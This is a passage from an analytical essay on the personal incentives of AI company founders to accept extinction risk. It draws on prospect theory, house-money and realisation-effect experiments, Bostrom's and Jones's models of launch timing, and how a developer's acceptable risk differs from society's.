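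Other leaders have mostly talked about the danger rather than what they personally hope to gain. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25% and emphasised the 75–90% chance that everything goes fine. Before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Taken literally, those companies are a prize that people can enjoy before the catastrophe. The supplement suggests that people who talk this way want to sound visionary and unworried.

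Statements like these are weak evidence of motive, because what people say in public can differ from what they tell themselves, and both can differ from what they expect to happen. The reasons they give also change. According to the supplement, AI researchers now often say China will build the technology first if they don't, but this was not the reason people gave when OpenAI began. Leaders who want power have an obvious reason to talk about the public good instead, as do leaders who sincerely care about it.

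### Control as a way to limit risk

A founder may want control to be more careful than investors would like. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the extra votes as a way to protect the founders from outside shareholder pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Anthropic has long argued that its safety mission calls for this kind of long-term control. The company's legal form also requires it to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. If investors demanded a dangerous release, founders with a majority of the votes could refuse much more easily.

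The same votes would help founders who wanted to move faster than their investors did, so we cannot infer from the voting structure which motive is stronger. Giving up a large profit, or the lead, for safety would be better evidence. Mowshowitz finds little reassurance in the filing. He thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. That could be a sensible policy for someone who thinks stopping alone would achieve little, but it would also suit someone who could not bear to come second.

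## How earlier gains change the taste for risk

Most of an AI founder's fortune is recent, and much of it is in unsold shares. If γ is above 1, being rich should make the founder less willing to risk death for more money. Having just become rich may have a separate effect, because people seem to judge a gamble partly by whether they are ahead or behind. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of choice, predicts in its simplest form that success makes people cautious, contrary to the common belief that it makes them reckless.

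### Gains and losses from a reference point

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published this theory, prospect theory, in 1979. In it, people value gains and losses, measured from a reference point, more than they value their total wealth. The reference point is often what a person already has, but it can also be what they used to have or what they hoped for. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to people's choices, in which a gain or loss of x has the value

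v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent makes each further unit of gain or loss matter slightly less than the last. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

Someone offered a sure gain of 50 or an even chance of 100 values the sure gain at 31.3 and the gamble at 28.8, so they take the sure gain. Someone who must accept a sure loss of 50 or an even chance of losing 100 values the sure loss at −70.4 and the gamble at −64.7, so they gamble. Kahneman and Tversky's original survey found this pattern in hypothetical choices. Of 95 people, 80% preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 92% preferred the gamble when the same sums were losses.

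A person who has just won is on the gains side of the curve, where they should be cautious. If they have got used to their new fortune, their reference point has risen to match it, and they should be even more cautious because any setback now counts as a loss. Success could make them bolder if their reference point stayed where it was before they won, or if it rose above what they have now.

Suppose a founder has $20 billion in shares and can take a gamble that leaves them with $10 billion or $35 billion at even odds. The table applies the formula to this gamble from three reference points, in billions of dollars.

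| The founder compares outcomes with | Value of keeping $20 billion | Average value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as when they started | 14.0 | 15.2 | Accept |
| The $20 billion they have | 0 | −3.1 | Refuse |
| A target of $35 billion | −24.4 | −19.1 | Accept |

The founder is equally rich in every row, so wealth cannot explain the difference.

A founder who still measures every outcome against having nothing accepts the gamble because it is favourable and no outcome feels like a loss. The same founder would narrowly refuse a fair gamble between $10 billion and $30 billion. A founder with an unmet target can be much bolder. One with a target of $30 billion would accept an even chance of $30 billion or $8.1 billion, even though that gamble loses almost $1 billion on average.

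### Playing with the house's money

In a 1990 study, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson told students that they had just won $30, then offered them an even chance of winning or losing $9. About 70% accepted, compared with 40% of those told they had just lost $30. Thaler and Johnson called this the house-money effect, after gamblers' name for money they have won from the casino. Losing did not always make people cautious, though. Among those told they had lost $30, 60% preferred a one-in-three chance of winning $30 to a sure $10, apparently because the gamble could bring them back to even.

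Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, describe the house-money effect with a simple formula. Let Z be a person's winnings so far, X the result of the next bet, and λ the strength of loss aversion:

v(X) = X if X ≥ −Z

v(X) = λ × (X + Z) − Z if X < −Z

A loss covered by earlier winnings hurts as much as an equal gain pleases, and any loss beyond those winnings hurts λ times as much. Suppose a bet wins 150 or loses 100 at even odds, and λ is 2.25. Someone with no winnings refuses it because the possible loss feels like 225, while someone already 100 ahead accepts it because the loss feels like only 100. A person starts accepting the bet when their winnings reach 60.

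In *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013) proposed much the same explanation, that losing recent winnings causes little distress, and tested it with 915 university students. The behavior of racetrack gamblers also fits this explanation quite well. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* followed individual bettors and found that they placed riskier bets after gains, mostly with the money they had won, and bet cautiously after losses.

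Studies do not always find this effect. In laboratory experiments, windfalls such as participation fees increase risk-taking more reliably than winnings from an earlier gamble do. But in a field experiment with 917 casino customers, those who received free play at the entrance placed smaller bets on average than the others. Founders also might not treat shares earned over years of work as the house's money, because people who think they deserve their fortune may guard it as carefully as they would a salary.

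### Paper gains and realised gains

A founder who has not sold any shares has only gained on paper. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, argued that the difference between paper and realised losses explains why some studies find more risk-taking after losses and others find less. People take more risk after a paper loss, but less after a realised one, meaning that money has moved from one account to another. Realising the loss closes the mental account, and the person starts again from a new reference point.

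Merkle and colleagues repeated one of Imas's experiments with 203 people and extended the analysis to gains. Each participant received an envelope containing €8 and could bet up to €2 on each of four throws of a die. A bet had a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake. After the third throw, a randomly chosen group handed over what they had lost or collected what they had won. The others saw their balance on a screen but exchanged no money until the end. The table shows how much each group changed its bet between the third and fourth throws, in US cents for Imas's data and euro cents for the later experiment.

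| | People | Paper result | Realised result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After losses, Imas | 53 | +23 | −15 | 38 |
| After losses, Merkle and colleagues | 115 | +4 | −12 | 16 |
| After gains, Imas's data | 24 | +47 | −8 | 55 |
| After gains, Merkle and colleagues | 71 | +13 | −9 | 22 |

The replication only partly succeeded for losses, where the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance. For gains, the difference appears in both data sets and averages 29 cents when they are combined.

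This is unusually clean evidence that something other than wealth affects the taste for risk. Winners in both groups knew how much they had gained, and the only planned difference was whether the experimenter had handed over the money. By the same logic, a founder who sold some shares and put the cash in a bank should become more cautious without becoming poorer. Elon Musk, who cannot easily sell his shares, may keep most of his gains on paper for a long time.

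However, the effect seems to depend on how likely and how large a win is. Merkle and colleagues ran two more experiments, with 304 people, that kept the average payoff the same but made winning more likely. In one, a bet had an even chance of paying 2.33 times the stake, and in the other, it had a five-in-six chance of paying 1.4 times the stake. Neither showed a significant difference between paper and realised results. With the even-odds bet, people who were ahead on paper bet 11 cents less on the last throw, though this could be chance. The effect may be weaker in these experiments because, under the formula for house money, people build up less of a cushion relative to what they could lose next when a win is likely but small.

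Founding a company resembles a long shot with a small possible loss. Releasing a dangerous AI system is closer to the opposite, a probable gain with a small chance of an enormous loss. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (2019) is the better guide to gambles of that kind. In this large experiment, people tended to choose likely small wins over long shots. They took more risk after a gain and less after a loss, and whether the result was realised or only on paper made little difference. Earlier success might therefore make a founder bolder, and selling shares would probably not reverse that.

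Some evidence for the effect comes from outside the laboratory. *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking* (2021) used slot-machine records from a casino, treating a customer's balance as a paper result during a visit and as a realised one after the customer left. *Representation Without Control* (2026), which looks for the effect in language models, counts these records as field evidence for it. But slot-machine bets are also long shots, so the records cannot show whether the effect holds for other gambles.

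### Traders and investors

Studies of professional traders, who risk real money, have found opposite effects. Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway (2005) found that futures traders in Chicago who had made money in the morning took less risk in the afternoon, as simple prospect theory predicts. Alex Frino and colleagues (2008) found that futures traders in Sydney took more risk after a profitable morning. The distinction between paper and realised gains does not obviously explain the difference, because both studies compare morning with afternoon trading in similar markets.

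Ordinary investors don't respond to gains consistently either. Merkle and colleagues cite a study in which clients of an Italian bank took more risk after unrealised gains, and another in which novice investors did so after gains in the stock market. But the American retirement savers in Meeuwis's data moved slightly out of stocks after gains, perhaps only because their salary then made up less of their wealth. In most field studies, a gain changes both how much a person owns and how they feel about it, and only an experiment can easily separate the two effects.

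### Higher targets

In papers published in 1987 and 1992, James March and Zur Shapira offered another explanation for boldness after success. They argued that managers pay attention to a target and to the point at which they would be ruined. Managers below the target take risks to reach it. Those just above it play safe, while those far above it can take risks again because a loss is less likely to put them below it. Managers who are thinking about ruin become cautious. Success also raises the target, because targets adapt to experience.

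A rising target is not enough to make a successful founder dissatisfied. Suppose a founder's wealth doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each year's target is halfway between the previous year's target and wealth. If the first target is 1, the fifth is about 5.4, and the founder would have to lose two-thirds of their wealth to fall below it. Even if their wealth stopped growing, the target would never exceed it. Success would leave the founder dissatisfied only if they expected the growth to continue or compared themselves with a rival who is ahead.

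Both seem plausible in AI. Someone whose company has just grown tenfold may regard a mere doubling as failure, and Musk's share awards even make the next target part of a contract. But the evidence for the general theory comes mostly from ordinary companies that are doing badly. Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas (1988) found that greater risk tended to go with lower returns among companies earning less than is typical for their industry, and with higher returns among those earning more. They took this as a sign that managers of struggling companies gamble to catch up. The pattern can also arise because companies that take risks and fail end up with low returns, and it is little evidence of whether successful managers set their targets too high.

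### Chief executives after success

Studies of successful chief executives are more directly relevant, though they tend to measure confidence as much as appetite for risk. Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick (1997) found that, in 106 large takeovers, chief executives paid more for the other company when their own had recently done well and when the press had praised them. Matthew Billett and Yiming Qian (2008) found that investors reacted neutrally, on average, to an executive's first acquisition but negatively to later ones. Executives were more likely to buy again if their earlier deals had gone well. Billett and Qian concluded that executives give themselves too much credit for early success.

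An executive who overpays may be no fonder of risk than before, and may just think the deal is safer than it is. Similarly, an AI founder with an unchanged taste for risk would be more willing to go ahead if past success persuaded them that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% instead of 1%. This founder is mistaken about the facts, so the example doesn't support the argument that a founder can rationally accept a higher risk. But it is at least as plausible as the house-money effect in explaining how a successful person might come to take a higher risk.

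Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2009) compared chief executives who had won awards from the business press with similar ones who had not. The winners' companies went on to perform worse, while the winners received more pay and spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. Success seems to have distracted some of them rather than made them more willing to take risks.

### When the stake is the founder's life

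None of these studies tests a decision much like the one an AI leader faces. Participants in the die experiment could bet at most €2 at a time, and the effect of holding a paper gain was about €0.20. No experiment involves a gamble on participants' lives. The effects appeared within minutes in the laboratory and within a day among the traders, so the studies do not show whether a founder would still feel ahead a year after a stock market listing.

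If the house-money effect extends to billionaires, it probably makes them more willing to risk their winnings than their lives. Merkle and colleagues looked at the 12 winners who could have staked more than their gains on the last bet. Eleven of them staked no more than they had won, which kept their original €8 safe. A founder who behaved the same way might spend a recent fortune on a speculative data centre but would refuse a bet that could take away the life they had before they were rich.

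An ambitious target gives a stronger reason to gamble, because missing it feels like a loss, but loss aversion may not be enough to justify the gamble. The founder who consumes 100 times the average and has γ = 2 should accept a risk of death of up to 0.14% for unlimited consumption. If they count anything less than that prize as a loss, and feel the shortfall 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain, their cutoff rises only to about 0.32%. To accept a 1% risk, they would have to feel that missing the target was about a hundredth as bad as dying. That is easier to imagine if the target is beating a rival than if it is another billion dollars.

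Prospect theory also gives a reason for caution, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. In the 1992 version of the theory, a 1% chance of a loss counts for about as much as a 4% chance would in an ordinary average. This weighting lowers the cutoff for the founder with the ambitious target from 0.32% to about 0.02%, well below where it started. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weights from choices about money, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact figure.

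Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) found that people who learned the odds of a gamble by trying it repeatedly, instead of reading a description, tended to give rare outcomes too little weight. A founder who has released ten models without a catastrophe may likewise give too little weight to the chance of one. If each release had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the founder would still have had about a 90% chance of getting through all ten, so a clean record is little reason to think the next release is safe.

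## Longer life as a reason to accept the risk

Even a billionaire will probably die within a few decades. If advanced AI could prevent that, a founder with all the money they could use would still have a great deal to gain. If it caused human extinction, they would personally lose only the years they had left.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette, a patient who refuses the surgery is still in danger, because the disease remains. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes.

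### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

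(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the cutoff would be 33%.

More generally, let m₀ be the mortality hazard now and m₁ the hazard after a successful launch. A constant hazard of m gives an average of 1/m years of life. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once is then better than never launching if

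x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the 33% cutoff would rise to 67%, and the 97% cutoff to 98.6%.

The calculation is the same as the earlier one for money, with years of life in place of the utility of consumption. The results differ so much because the utility of consumption may have a ceiling that a rich person has nearly reached, whereas Bostrom values the thousandth extra year as much as the first.

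### When distant years count for less

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If a person discounts the future at a rate ρ, a life with a constant hazard of m is worth 1/(m + ρ) instead of 1/m. With a discount rate of 3%, 40 expected years are worth 18.2 years today and 1,400 expected years are worth 32.6. The cutoff falls from 97% to about 44%. Even immortality would raise it only to 45%, because an endless life is worth 33.3 years at this discount rate.

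Discounting therefore limits the value of a long life, much as γ above 1 limits the value of consumption. But the limit on life is far less restrictive, because 40 remaining years are worth only about half of the maximum. If AI gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the discounted cutoff would be 15%.

Even a person who doesn't care when their extra years come may value each one less the more years they already expect. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Drawing on studies of how people value health, he raises the total number of discounted years to the power 0.74, which would put the cutoff for doubling a lifespan at 40%. Combined with the 3% discount rate, this lowers the cutoff for 1,400 years from 44% to about 35%. But those studies concern ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same power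 would apply to lives that last many centuries.

Some people think about 70 years makes a full life and further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and notes that it would favour waiting much longer. He suspects the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. Very old people don't seem to share the view, even in poor health. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

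### Lower mortality in Jones's model

Longer life makes a similar difference in the growth and extinction model, where money alone gave such low cutoffs. Jones supposes that AI brings growth of 10% a year and also cuts the mortality hazard from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The lower mortality raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29% with γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with γ = 3. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change a person's chance of being alive, while extra consumption counts only through a utility function with a ceiling.

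Nearly all of the 29% comes from the longer life. If AI halved mortality but left growth at its usual 2%, the cutoff would still be about 26%. The founder who consumes 100 times the average should accept at most a 0.14% risk of death for unlimited consumption, but about 25% for the same halving of mortality. Longer life therefore fixes the weakest point in the argument about AI leaders by giving even a very rich founder a reason to accept a large risk, but an ordinary person has nearly the same cutoff.

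Jones also finds that caring more about the long run can make a large risk more acceptable. If he discounts the future much less, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when mortality stays the same, but rises from 30% to 91% when mortality halves. This result applies to a planner who adds up everyone's utility, including that of future generations, who would also live longer. It does not directly apply to one selfish person, although less discounting also raises that person's cutoff.

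### Why better than never does not mean now

A patient who would be right to have an operation today may still do better to wait a year for a more skilful surgeon. Similarly, a cutoff of 97% applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. If safety research is making the system less dangerous, the person should weigh how much another year of research would raise their chance of surviving the launch against their chance of dying during that year.

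Suppose the risk from launching is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But someone with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, and the launch would have gone well in 80% of cases, so waiting also gives them about a 2% chance of dying before a launch that would have benefited them. The two effects are nearly equal, and in Bostrom's model the best delay is only eight months. If the risk were 50%, a year of the same research would lower it by 5 points, while the chance of missing a good launch would be only 1.25%.

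If the risk falls at a continuous rate r, the person should launch once it has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This is close to the rule for humanity as a whole in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). The table shows the threshold at different rates of progress, along with Bostrom's best delays, all without discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
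|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Being able to wait affects the calculation more than almost anything else. If research lowers the risk by just 10% a year, the highest risk a person should accept falls from 97% to 19%. Delays are longest when progress is fairly slow, because very fast progress soon makes the risk low enough, while there is little to gain from waiting if there is hardly any progress.

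Discounting at 3% changes the best delay only a little when research is fast, but a lot when it is slow. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, discounting raises the best delay from 14 years to 76. Someone with a hazard of death of 1/40 a year has only about a 15% chance of living that long, so for them this delay is nearly the same as never launching.

A bigger prize does little to justify haste, because someone who values the prize more also has more reason to make sure they survive to enjoy it. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, the risk threshold for launching in Bostrom's formula never exceeds 34%, even if life after the launch is infinitely good. The same limit applies to a founder who wants wealth or power, provided the prize will still be available after the delay. If the founder also faces a 20% yearly hazard of losing it to a rival, the limit rises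 to about 71%.

A longer life is different, because a founder could receive it whichever company built the AI. A founder who wants to live for centuries has a reason to want someone to succeed soon, but no reason to be first unless they think their rivals are more likely to kill everyone.

### A short pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system directly. In one scenario, this system already exists but nobody has deployed it widely. Safety work then lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. Bostrom also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and applies the 3% discount rate and the diminishing value of extra years.

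The best pause is then 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. At a starting risk of 1%, the person should launch immediately.

Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed phases ends, so their lengths depend heavily on a schedule that Bostrom made up for illustration. The pauses can also leave a great deal of risk. Safety work in the first 1.3 years cuts the risk by nearly half, so a person who starts with a 50% risk would launch at about 26%.

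In some scenarios it is even best to reach the finished system sooner and then pause before launching it, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, the risk is now 20%, and research before then lowers the risk by only 5% a year. If the developer could have the system immediately, the best choice would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

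The advice to hurry now and pause later is good only if the pause works. Bostrom thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading company uses up its own lead, but he says any lead is now only a few months. A company could perhaps pause for 3.6 months alone, but a 1.3-year pause would probably need an agreement with its rivals or action by governments. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military projects or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. Developers who follow the advice could therefore hurry and then fail to pause.

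Bostrom also considers a developer who does not know how dangerous the system is and learns from tests. The developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the scenario where the system already exists, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. The tests in this model are rare and not very sensitive, so more frequent or more sensitive tests might help more. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge will change their plans when the system fails one.

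### Who gains most from haste

The argument for haste is strongest for people who will otherwise die soon. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to people with different numbers of years left, assuming a successful launch would give each of them 1,400 years.

| Expected years left | Now or never, no discounting | Now or never, 3% discount rate | Able to wait, 3% discount rate, risk falls 10% a year |
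|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 76% | 42% |
| 40 | 97% | 44% | 15% |
| 70 | 95% | 31% | 9% |

A healthy middle-aged founder is close to the second row, while an elderly person with no money has a much stronger selfish reason to hurry. Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people also have less to lose and more to gain, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch.

Longer life is the strongest selfish reason for a rich person to accept a high risk of extinction, but it does not depend on being rich or in charge. It therefore does not by itself explain why AI leaders would accept more risk than other people. A leader would accept a higher risk for this reason only if they were older or more seriously ill, discounted the future less, or were more confident that AI will cure ageing.

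### Doubts about the benefits

Confidence that the cure will work matters a great deal if the person discounts the future. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and lifespans otherwise stay the same. Without discounting, the cutoff falls from 97% to 77%, because even a small chance of so many years is worth a lot. With a 3% discount rate, it falls from 44% to about 7%.

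Ordinary medicine might also produce an effective treatment for ageing without AI, which Bostrom agrees would make waiting much less harmful. In the scenario with a finished system, if mortality fell to 1/1,400 a year before the launch, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years with a starting risk of 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years with a starting risk of 80%. He doubts that such a treatment will arrive soon, since progress has been slow and new treatments take years to test and distribute. But he treats it as a separate case and does not estimate how likely it is, so his main results probably favour haste too much.

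The calculation also treats every failure as a quick death. Commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that a powerful AI, or whoever controlled it, could instead keep people alive in misery. Someone who takes that possibility seriously should set a lower cutoff, for the reasons given earlier about outcomes worse than death.

### Future generations, children and consent

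Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, so his calculation for everyone gives the same answer as an average person's selfish calculation. One of Häggström's main complaints in *Full speed ahead!*, a critical response to the paper, is that Bostrom leaves out future people, especially since his earlier work did so much to persuade people to care about the distant future. Ageing kills individuals but lets humanity continue, whereas extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later.

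Caring about humanity's survival lowers the risk a person will accept. The person with 40 years left and a 3% discount rate has a cutoff of 44%. If they think the end of humanity would be as bad as losing their own remaining life, and count it on top of that loss, their cutoff falls to about 28%. For it to fall to 1%, they would have to care about humanity's survival 77 times as much as about their own remaining life. Some people do, but that is a lot to expect of a founder who mostly wants to live.

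In the online discussion, Bostrom wrote that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete view of ethics, but thinks it is worth studying separately as part of a more complicated one. Oliver Habryka objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and the example shows that even a modest concern for the future can lower the cutoff a good deal.

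Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, objected that people alive now want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel out. This may work for years of life, because a child's cutoff in the last table is lower than a middle-aged person's and an elderly parent's is higher. But it doesn't answer the point about the world ending, since someone can want humanity to go on after they and everyone they know have died.

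The 97% figure has drawn the most criticism. Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected share of people who die, so in his simplest model a 97% chance of extinction is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain to give the rest 1,400 years each. One critic observed that almost everyone would find the certain killing horrifying, and that the gamble is worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Jones likewise notes that his own model treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would see the two differently, which could justify a lower cutoff.

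Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. It is not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and it leaves out diminishing returns to extra years and how the benefits are distributed. The paper warns that its results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

Häggström does not think such warnings are enough. He complains that Bostrom can disown the conclusion as a mere calculation while readers take it as advice, and he worries especially about its effect on Dario Amodei. This may already be happening. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), the online personality Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development, praised Bostrom for endorsing acceleration. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

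Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey for this, and people who have never thought about living that long might change their minds once they considered it. But a surgeon is not allowed to operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgery would raise the patient's life expectancy.

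## The developer's acceptable risk compared with society's

A longer life would tempt nearly everyone, so its appeal does not explain any gap between the developer's cutoff for acceptable risk and society's. The number of deaths does not by itself make society more cautious either, even though the developer counts one death and society counts eight billion.

### Why population cancels

In the simpler of Jones's two models, a society of N people should keep running an AI as long as

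δ × N × v(c) < g × N

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth that the AI brings, and v(c) is again the value of a year of life relative to consumption. N is on both sides, so the answer is the same for one person as for eight billion. Suppose an AI brings a 1% risk of extinction and would make every survivor's life 2% better. On average it costs 80 million lives, but the improvement is worth as much as 158 million lives at their present quality.

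People may still fear dying together more than dying separately. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner point out that humanity can make up for individual deaths by having children, but not for extinction. They cite an argument that evolution should therefore favour more caution about risks that hit everyone at once. But a developer might well share that instinct, so it does not obviously set developers apart from other people.

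### Unequal gains

Population size drops out of the calculation only if the people who bear the risk also share the gain. With γ = 2, an average American should accept up to a 14% risk of death in exchange for unlimited consumption. The table shows what happens if everyone starts from that average but only some of them receive the gain.

| Share of people who get unlimited consumption | Society's cutoff | Cutoff of someone sure to get it |
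|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14% | 14% |
| One in ten | 1.6% | 14% |
| One in a hundred | 0.17% | 14% |

The last column fits an AI company's employee on an ordinary income better than it fits a founder. A founder who already consumes 100 times the average has a cutoff of only 0.14% for money, and society's cutoff could easily be higher. If AI also made the poor rich, someone who now consumes half the American average should accept a risk of 29%, and someone who consumes a quarter of it should accept 57%. A founder who cared only about money would then be too cautious from society's point of view.

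A prize such as power or first place can reverse this. Suppose success would make the founder's life 50% better and everyone else's 2% better. The founder would then accept a risk of up to 33%, while everyone else would accept only about 2%. If the risk is 10%, going ahead gives the founder an expected gain of about a third of a life and the rest of humanity an expected loss equivalent to 656 million lives.

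The number of people also matters when one party pays for safety and everyone benefits. The founder who consumes 100 times the average would pay at most about $11 million to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying (with γ = 2). If eight billion people run the same risk and each life is valued at only $1 million, removing it is worth $800 billion. This gap is probably a larger source of conflict than the decision to launch, because a developer decides every day how much to spend on safety.

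### People not yet born

Future generations would lose everything if humanity went extinct, but they would also benefit if the bet succeeded. If their gains would be proportionally as large as those of people alive now, counting them doesn't change the risk society should accept, just as population size doesn't. Counting them lowers that risk if they would have become rich or long-lived even without the bet.

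Jones's second model shows this for wealth. If AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, and γ = 2, the cutoff is

1/7 × 1/(1 + g₀/d)

where g₀ is ordinary growth without AI and d is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, after allowing for births and deaths. With growth of 2%, the cutoff is 7.1% if d is 2%, but 0.7% if d is 0.1%, and it approaches zero as d does. A patient planner would be risking an immense future to make its first few centuries richer.

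Jones describes a world in which the same number of people are born each year and AI would double their lifespans. A planner who counts every generation equally should accept up to a 50% risk, the same as a selfish person who values every year equally. But if ordinary medicine would also double lifespans after five generations, and humanity would otherwise last for 100 generations, the gamble helps only the first five and endangers all 100. The planner's cutoff then falls to 2.5%, while the selfish person's stays at 50%.

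This separates the living from the unborn, and a selfish developer is on the same side as any other selfish person alive today.

### People die sooner than humanity does

Waiting is more dangerous for one person than for humanity, even if future people are given no extra weight, because a person will probably die within decades. Binder's launch rule, which resembles Bostrom's, makes the difference easy to calculate.

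Let m be the yearly hazard of dying before the launch, and x(t) the risk from launching at time t. Safety research reduces x at a yearly rate of λ. If a successful launch removes all other dangers, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

P(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − x(t))

Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of λx, but brings a chance m(1 − x) of dying before a launch that would have gone well. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which gives

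x = m/(m + λ)

Suppose research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. For humanity, with a background extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, the launch should wait until the risk falls to about 1%, whereas for a person with a mortality hazard of 1% a year, it should go ahead at about 9%. The next table applies both rules to a starting risk of 20%.

| | Humanity's rule | The person's rule |
|---|---|---|
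| Risk at launch | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Wait | 30 years | 8 years |
| Humanity's chance of surviving | 96% | 90% |
| The person's chance of surviving | 73% | 84% |

The person gains 11 percentage points by launching early, and humanity loses 6. With faster research, at 50% a year, the thresholds fall to 0.2% and 2%. With no progress, both rules imply launching immediately at any risk short of certain death. That conclusion is hard to accept for humanity, and it follows from assuming that a launch is the only way to escape the background danger.

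Binder worries that sharing a safety technique could backfire if it made a system safe enough for a selfish developer to launch but not safe enough for humanity. This does not happen in the model. If the risk is 12%, the selfish developer waits nearly three years and launches at 9.1%. If a new technique halves the risk, they launch today at 6%, which is better for humanity too. The worry makes more sense if something else, such as a regulator, would have permanently blocked a launch at 12% but would allow one at 6%.

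Catastrophe may also come long after the launch, as Katja Grace expects in many of the scenarios she considers for AI Impacts. A person who can expect to live another 40 years has only about an even chance of being alive in 30. To them, a 10% risk of extinction 30 years from now is no worse than a 4.7% risk today, or 1.9% if they discount the future at 3% a year. With that discount rate, they should accept certain extinction in 44 years if AI made their life 10% better until then. Growiec and Prettner's planner, with the same discount rate and γ = 1.5, would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away, even though AI raises growth to 30% a year.

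### Whether someone else would build it anyway

The belief that a rival would build the same system anyway can excuse only the developer, because society as a whole has no rival.

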